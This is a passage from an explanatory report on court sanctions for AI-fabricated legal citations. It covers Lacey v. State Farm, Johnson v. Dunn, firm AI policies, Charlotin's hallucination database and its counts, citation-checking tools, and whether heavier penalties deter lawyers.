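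Wilner found that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was "tantamount to bad faith". He thought the misleading correction was perhaps the worst part. He struck the briefs, denied Lacey the documents she wanted and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, with each liable for the full amount. About $26,100 of this was Wilner's own fees, which State Farm had advanced, although LawSites described the whole sum as the defendant's legal fees. The firms had already agreed to cover his fees for dealing with the errors. Only $5,000 was for State Farm's lawyers, who had put their costs at nearly $25,000. Patrice thought the total too low to deter other firms, given that Mata was almost two years old.

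Wilner spared the individual lawyers because they had fully admitted their mistakes, and he called the episode a "collective debacle". K&L Gates asked him to spare the firm as well. It blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without training, none of them had used AI on the brief, and the firm had not signed or filed it. Wilner still held the firm responsible for failing to check the outline and for its part in the false correction. A firm can therefore be held responsible for a brief it helped write, even if another firm signs it. Wilner acknowledged that Lacey was not at fault, and she paid none of the money, but she lost the dispute over the documents.

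### Johnson v. Dunn

In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from a case but did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow. The firm was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Johnson's lawyers found five false citations in two motions that Butler Snow had filed in May.

According to the *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added the citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford proofread the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read one motion and skimmed the other, concentrating on the facts and headings. He let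 Cranford put his name on both.

Rule 11 does not cover motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power. Sanctions under that power require bad faith or something equivalent, and she found it in all three lawyers. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings about AI. Cranford could have exposed the problem with a spot check. Lunsford had neither verified the motions nor asked anyone else to. Three hours after Manasco ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, he asked to be excused from the hearing.

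Two more Butler Snow lawyers appeared in the signature blocks, and Manasco released both. Cranford had listed Lynette Potter by mistake. Daniel Chism, an associate, had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them. Like Goody in Wadsworth, Chism had not reviewed the filing. But Goody did not dispute that Ayala had permission to sign for her, while nothing showed that Chism had let anyone use his signature. A lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check a filing, but must first have taken on that duty.

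Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers and referred them to the bar authorities. She also made them send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. She imposed no fine because, in her view, there would not be so many cases to cite if fines and embarrassment worked. But a list of violations leaves out every lawyer whom an earlier fine made more careful, which weakens that inference. She had a better reason in this case, since Alabama's attorney general still wanted Lunsford as his lawyer and a fine would have let that arrangement continue.

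EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* questions such severity and argues for sanctions that better fit the conduct. Cranford's treatment is the hardest to reconcile with other cases. Like Morgan, he trusted an experienced colleague and did not know that AI was involved. He did file the motions himself, but Morgan paid $1,000 and stayed on his case, while Cranford was removed from his and faced a bar referral. Other judges have still removed lawyers since then. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

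### Whether a policy should protect the firm

Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers about AI in June 2023. Its policy required them to get written permission before using AI for research and then to check the results fully. After the false citations came to light, it hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to examine the lawyers' other work in the Alabama federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. Morgan Lewis reviewed more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Manasco concluded that Butler Snow had acted reasonably and released it.

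The policy was only part of the reason. Butler Snow had told her it would accept any sanction, and had acknowledged that Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility. But because the rule did not apply to these motions, she could penalize the firm only if it had acted in bad faith itself. The same policy might protect a firm less if the false citations appeared in a motion that Rule 11 covers.

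There is a reasonable case for sparing firms like this one from sanctions. A firm that has trained its lawyers and restricted risky tools has already done much of what a sanction would push it to do. If judges treat careful and careless firms alike, firms have less reason to take precautions. Holding individuals responsible also gives each signer a reason to read the document.

But a firm profits from its lawyers' filings and is best placed to organize checks across a team. Policies have also failed at well-resourced firms. In *When AI Policies Fail*, retired judge Ralph Artigliere (2025) notes that Butler Snow had an AI committee, seasoned litigators and more than $40 million in payments from its client since 2020. Gordon Rees, another large firm, apologized later in 2025 for false citations in an Alabama bankruptcy case. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, apologized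 to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with fabricated citations, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

The case for holding firms responsible seems stronger, because their policies dealt mainly with the use of AI, and most of the lawyers who failed to check had not used it. K&L Gates restricted the tools, but the invented cases arrived by email from another firm. Butler Snow told Reeves to verify AI output, but junior lawyers in his group had a long-standing practice of not checking what their seniors added. The firm's general counsel conceded that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must do so. Butler Snow did not plan a rule requiring someone to confirm every citation before filing, whatever its source, until after the false citations.

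An AI policy is therefore a good reason to reduce a firm's penalty, but not to waive it. A firm that already required a check of every citation would have a better case for avoiding a penalty, even though such checks can fail, as happened at Latham & Watkins, where nobody noticed a wrong title.

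## Why the cases kept multiplying, and what the count shows

New cases still surprised Ambrogi in February 2024, when he suggested that AI might weed out lazy and incompetent lawyers. By May 2025, he was calling filings with fabricated citations a "distressingly familiar pattern" in a LawSites post. He ended the post under the heading "When Will Lawyers Learn?" and told readers to expect a similar headline the next month.

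In June 2025 Ambrogi also began to report totals, writing on LawSites that there had been at least 160 cases and citing a public database kept by Damien Charlotin. Xira's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, A Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) is a copy of that post. In March 2026 he reported that US courts had recorded 487 instances in 2025, more than ten times the 2024 total, and that licensed attorneys accounted for 37.8% of them. Xira's *Legal Industry Reaches AI Tipping Point* (2026) shows that he took those figures from an annual industry report by SurePoint Technologies, which had taken them from Charlotin.

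Fabricated citations are a small part of what Ambrogi writes about. His year-end review, LawNext's *The 10 Legal Tech Trends That Defined 2025* (2026), does not list them as a trend, but it does list the rapid growth in lawyers' use of AI. It also mentions a study suggesting that AI tools can now match or beat human lawyers at legal research. Ambrogi criticizes lawyers for failing to check AI's work, not for using AI.

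### Charlotin's database

Charlotin is a French lawyer and researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he realized how little data there was on AI hallucinations in law. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Because he started after the 2023 and 2024 decisions were issued, he may have missed more of them than of later ones, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was.

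Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from some decisions that Charlotin includes as a judgment call, and it does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Its total counts more than fabricated citations, because it also includes misquoted and misrepresented cases, and even the Latham & Watkins footnote. In many entries the court never established which tool the filer had used, and Charlotin marks the AI use as "implied".

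The list includes both lawyers and self-represented litigants, with a label that lets users separate them. Self-represented litigants were involved from the start. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) notes that one of them filed the fake citations in Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association, decided eight days before the Mata sanctions.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) offers a useful check on his US figures. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main subscription databases, now attach a warning to decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. In early June 2026 the three counts were:

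| | Federal cases | State cases |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

The federal counts are close, so Charlotin's is probably a fair record of what federal judges have written. The state counts differ by more than a factor of two, so they deserve little weight.

His worldwide total has grown as follows:

- Early June 2025: 149, with 39 new cases in May alone, according to eDiscovery Today
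- December 29, 2025: 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025)
- May 29, 2026: 1,502, by Charlotin's own count
- November 23, 2026: 2,334, according to Robert

In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted the U.S. cases in Charlotin's database on July 27, 2026. She found 11 from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026 by that date. Lawyers were responsible for 208 of the 2025 cases and 256 of the 2026 cases. Her 2025 total is higher than the 487 that Ambrogi reported, probably because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions as he finds them.

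The number of cases now seems to be falling, but those late additions make the trend less certain. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. These add up to 1,390, but the database has grown by about 1,620 since the end of December. The other 230 or so are presumably decisions from before 2026 that Charlotin found later. If he finds as many late cases from this year, the fall between the second and third quarters could disappear.

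The rapid growth does seem to have stopped, though. Charlotin added about 5.2 cases a day between late December and late May, and about 4.7 a day over the following six months. Britain may be an exception. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected UK cases. It had 76 cases in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

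### The argument that lawyers are not learning

Ambrogi never sets out his argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Lawyers have had plenty of warning that AI invents cases.
2. Checking whether a case exists is easy.
3. The number of cases keeps rising.
4. Therefore lawyers are not learning.

Lawyers had plenty of warnings, including the ethics opinions, judges' rulings and many articles that Ambrogi mentions. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, Willison (2025) recalls having "naively assumed" that the first widely reported case would keep other lawyers from repeating the mistake. Many lawyers did recognize the risk. In a LexisNexis survey of 543 legal professionals described by Dimitrov (2026), 83% of lawyers worried about inaccurate or fabricated output, up from 57% at the start of 2024.

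But a warning that reaches most lawyers still misses some, and those are the ones likely to end up in the database. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found only five lawyers who appeared in more than one, including Christopher Kachouroff. New offenders could keep appearing steadily even if most lawyers had learned from the warnings, and even if most sanctioned lawyers had learned from their own mistakes.

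Checking whether a cited case exists is easy, since CourtListener is free. Lookups were briefly less reliable after Judge Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his ruling, because Westlaw and Lexis both copied its full text into their collections and linked its citations to other cases. According to UNC Law Library, they fixed this within days. Free databases also have gaps, which matter more to people without a subscription. Pfefferkorn adds that solo lawyers often lack time and support. That helps explain why they skip the check, but a lawyer with no time to look up a case can leave the citation out.

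The rising count is the weakest part of the argument because most of the US cases in 2025 and 2026 involved self-represented litigants, whose mistakes are not evidence about lawyers. They accounted for 308 of the 524 cases in 2025 and 405 of the 668 in 2026 up to late July. But cases involving lawyers also rose. There were at most 37 in 2024, which was the total for all litigants that year, and 208 in 2025. The 2026 figure for lawyers had passed 208 by July.

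The trouble is that the number of cases depends on three things: how many filings people prepare with AI, how often those filings contain a hallucination, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Only the second could show whether lawyers are learning. Here is a hypothetical example, with invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 60,000 |
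| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 200 | 600 |
| Share of those that a court notices and discusses | 10% | 20% |
| Cases in the database | 20 | 120 |

The count rises sixfold even though the error rate has halved, so a reader who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that filers had become much more careless.

There is good evidence that AI use has grown quickly. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), one of Ambrogi's reports, says that nearly seven in ten legal professionals used generative AI for work by autumn 2025. A doubling of users cannot by itself explain a rise from at most 37 lawyer cases to 208, but the same users may also be relying on AI for many more filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found that, among the complaints examined from Santa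 Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. That estimate is rough, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

Detection has probably improved too. Judges now know what to look for and expect opposing lawyers to check as well. Currier quotes a June 2026 ABA Journal report that courts had admonished lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in the other side's papers. In at least two cases, judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the errors. Nobody knows what share of hallucinations courts catch, or therefore how much of the rise comes from better detection.

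Whether the error rate has fallen is much less clear. It depends on the models as well as the lawyers, and newer versions of ChatGPT were not always more accurate in the test by Liu and colleagues. Newer models also put more citations in each document and drew on less famous cases, which take longer to check. A small error rate per citation can mean a large one per filing. If each citation independently has probability *p* of being fake, the chance that a draft with *n* citations contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten citations, this is about 12% at the best rate in their test (1.23%) and about 49% at GPT-5.1's rate (6.57%). Errors may cluster in a few drafts, which would lower both figures. Even so, a lawyer can check two or three citations, find them all genuine and file a brief that contains a fake one.

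The count establishes that hundreds of lawyers have filed papers without reading the cases in them, years after Mata. That is enough to support most of Ambrogi's complaint, but it does not establish that lawyers as a group are failing to learn. The number is also small compared with the roughly 633,000 civil cases pending in federal courts alone in 2025, and Robert quotes Charlotin as saying "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". But Charlotin's database can include only the cases that a court noticed.

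### Which firms appear in the cases

Ambrogi found it "even more distressing" that one of the firms in Lacey v. State Farm was a major international one. Stories about firms like K&L Gates, Morgan & Morgan and Butler Snow attract attention because readers expect better of them, and the coverage can make large firms seem like typical offenders.

Pfefferkorn's figures, however, show mostly small practices. She downloaded the US cases from Charlotin's database on October 9, 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, and looked up the size of each firm. Her 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some filings came from more than one. Of these, 65 (50.4%) were lawyers practicing alone and 51 (39.5%) were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms were larger, including the three famous ones named above. The typical case in her sample involved a small practice representing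 a plaintiff, and ChatGPT was the most common tool in the 34 cases where the tool was identified.

Solo and small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would supply most of the cases even if every firm had the same error rate. The count therefore doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. To compare the rates, she would need to know how many AI-assisted documents each size of firm files. Large firms may also have more people to catch a mistake before a judge does. Some of her firm sizes are guesses, particularly for solo lawyers without a website, but wrong guesses could hardly change a result as lopsided as 116 out of 129.

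She also left out 160 cases involving self-represented litigants. She argues that training courses and bar opinions cannot help them, and many use free AI tools because they cannot afford a lawyer.

### What citation checkers catch

Ambrogi advises lawyers to read every source they cite and confirm that it is what they say it is. He recommends automatic checkers only as a last safeguard. In June 2025 he tried one, LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, which extracts a document's citations and compares them with CourtListener. It flagged all the invented cases in the Mata filing in about 50 seconds. It also caught the fake citations he had added to one of his own old briefs.

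The tool also raised false alarms. It gave cases with only a Westlaw number the same message as the ones Ambrogi had made up. It also rejected a genuine case because his brief abbreviated "United States Department of Justice", which lowered the similarity of the names to 71.7%, below the required 80%. Ambrogi did not mind, since he preferred too many warnings to too few. That is sensible for a lawyer checking one brief, though someone who gets many false alarms may start to ignore them. The tool did not check statutes, regulations or articles.

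In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, Hicks (2026) says that the site's free lookup will expose a fake case, but that only a careful read will show whether a real case supports the point. Checking whether a later court has overturned that case requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions.

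Some tools are meant to do more. In December 2025 Ambrogi covered one from Clearbrief that compares each sentence with its source, checks quotations and records who reviewed what. Xira's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) presents it as a way for partners to sign papers with more confidence. The record might have helped in a case like Johnson v. Dunn, where junior lawyers did not check what their seniors had added, but only if someone had run the report after the last change. The post relies largely on the company's account and, unlike the post on CiteCheck, describes no test by Ambrogi.

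In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well AI models can check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, inserted errors into half of them and added 300 AI-written summaries of cases. GPT-5, a model from 2025, did best when it could search legal databases, and found 84.4% of the errors. It reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It also caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. They attribute the difficulty with page references to free databases, which often lack the official page numbers.

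False alarms were a bigger problem. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 55%. This implies that only about four in ten alarms were correct. The proportion would probably be lower for an ordinary brief, which would have fewer errors than the test, where about a quarter of the citations contained one. Newer models may well do better, but a lawyer can use a checker like this one only to decide where to look, not to replace the reading that Ambrogi recommends.

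In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to explicitly require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately. This adds little to lawyers' duties, since they already had to make a reasonable inquiry. If self-represented litigants read the rule, it may help them more.

### Whether heavier penalties have worked

Penalties can now be much larger than the $5,000 in Mata. Ambrogi's Clearbrief post mentions an order to pay $85,000 in sanctions and fees. Langham sees a continuing crackdown in 2026 and writes that judges' patience "has evaporated".

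Her own figures do not support that. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 cases in 2026 up to late July (9%). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 59 to 21. Four penalties exceeded $50,000 in 2025, against two in 2026, and the most common range in both years was $1,000 to $5,000. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision on penalties, so the final figures will be higher, but the typical case has not become more expensive.

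Judges disagree about how much punishment is enough to deter lawyers. In HoosierVac, an Indiana case, one judge recommended a $15,000 fine, writing that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". The court later imposed $6,000 and called it sufficient. In Ko v. Li, according to Charlotin, Judge Myers dropped the contempt proceedings partly because press reports had already deterred Lee and others. The proceedings resumed after it emerged that Lee had not been fully honest with him.

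The mix of filers gives little sign that the apparent fall in cases during 2026 was a delayed effect of sanctions. Heavy fines and bar referrals threaten lawyers far more than people representing themselves, so if they were working, the lawyers' share of cases should drop. It barely changed, from 40% in 2025 to 38% in 2026 up to late July. Better models would reduce errors by both groups, and Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits improved models and tools for the decline. Some of the year's heavier penalties came in Couvrette, LNU v. Blanche and Withers, but quarterly totals are too coarse to show the effect of those three rulings.

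Courts also continue to impose serious penalties on lawyers. In September 2026, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a federal judge had barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. The attorney had relied on fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings.
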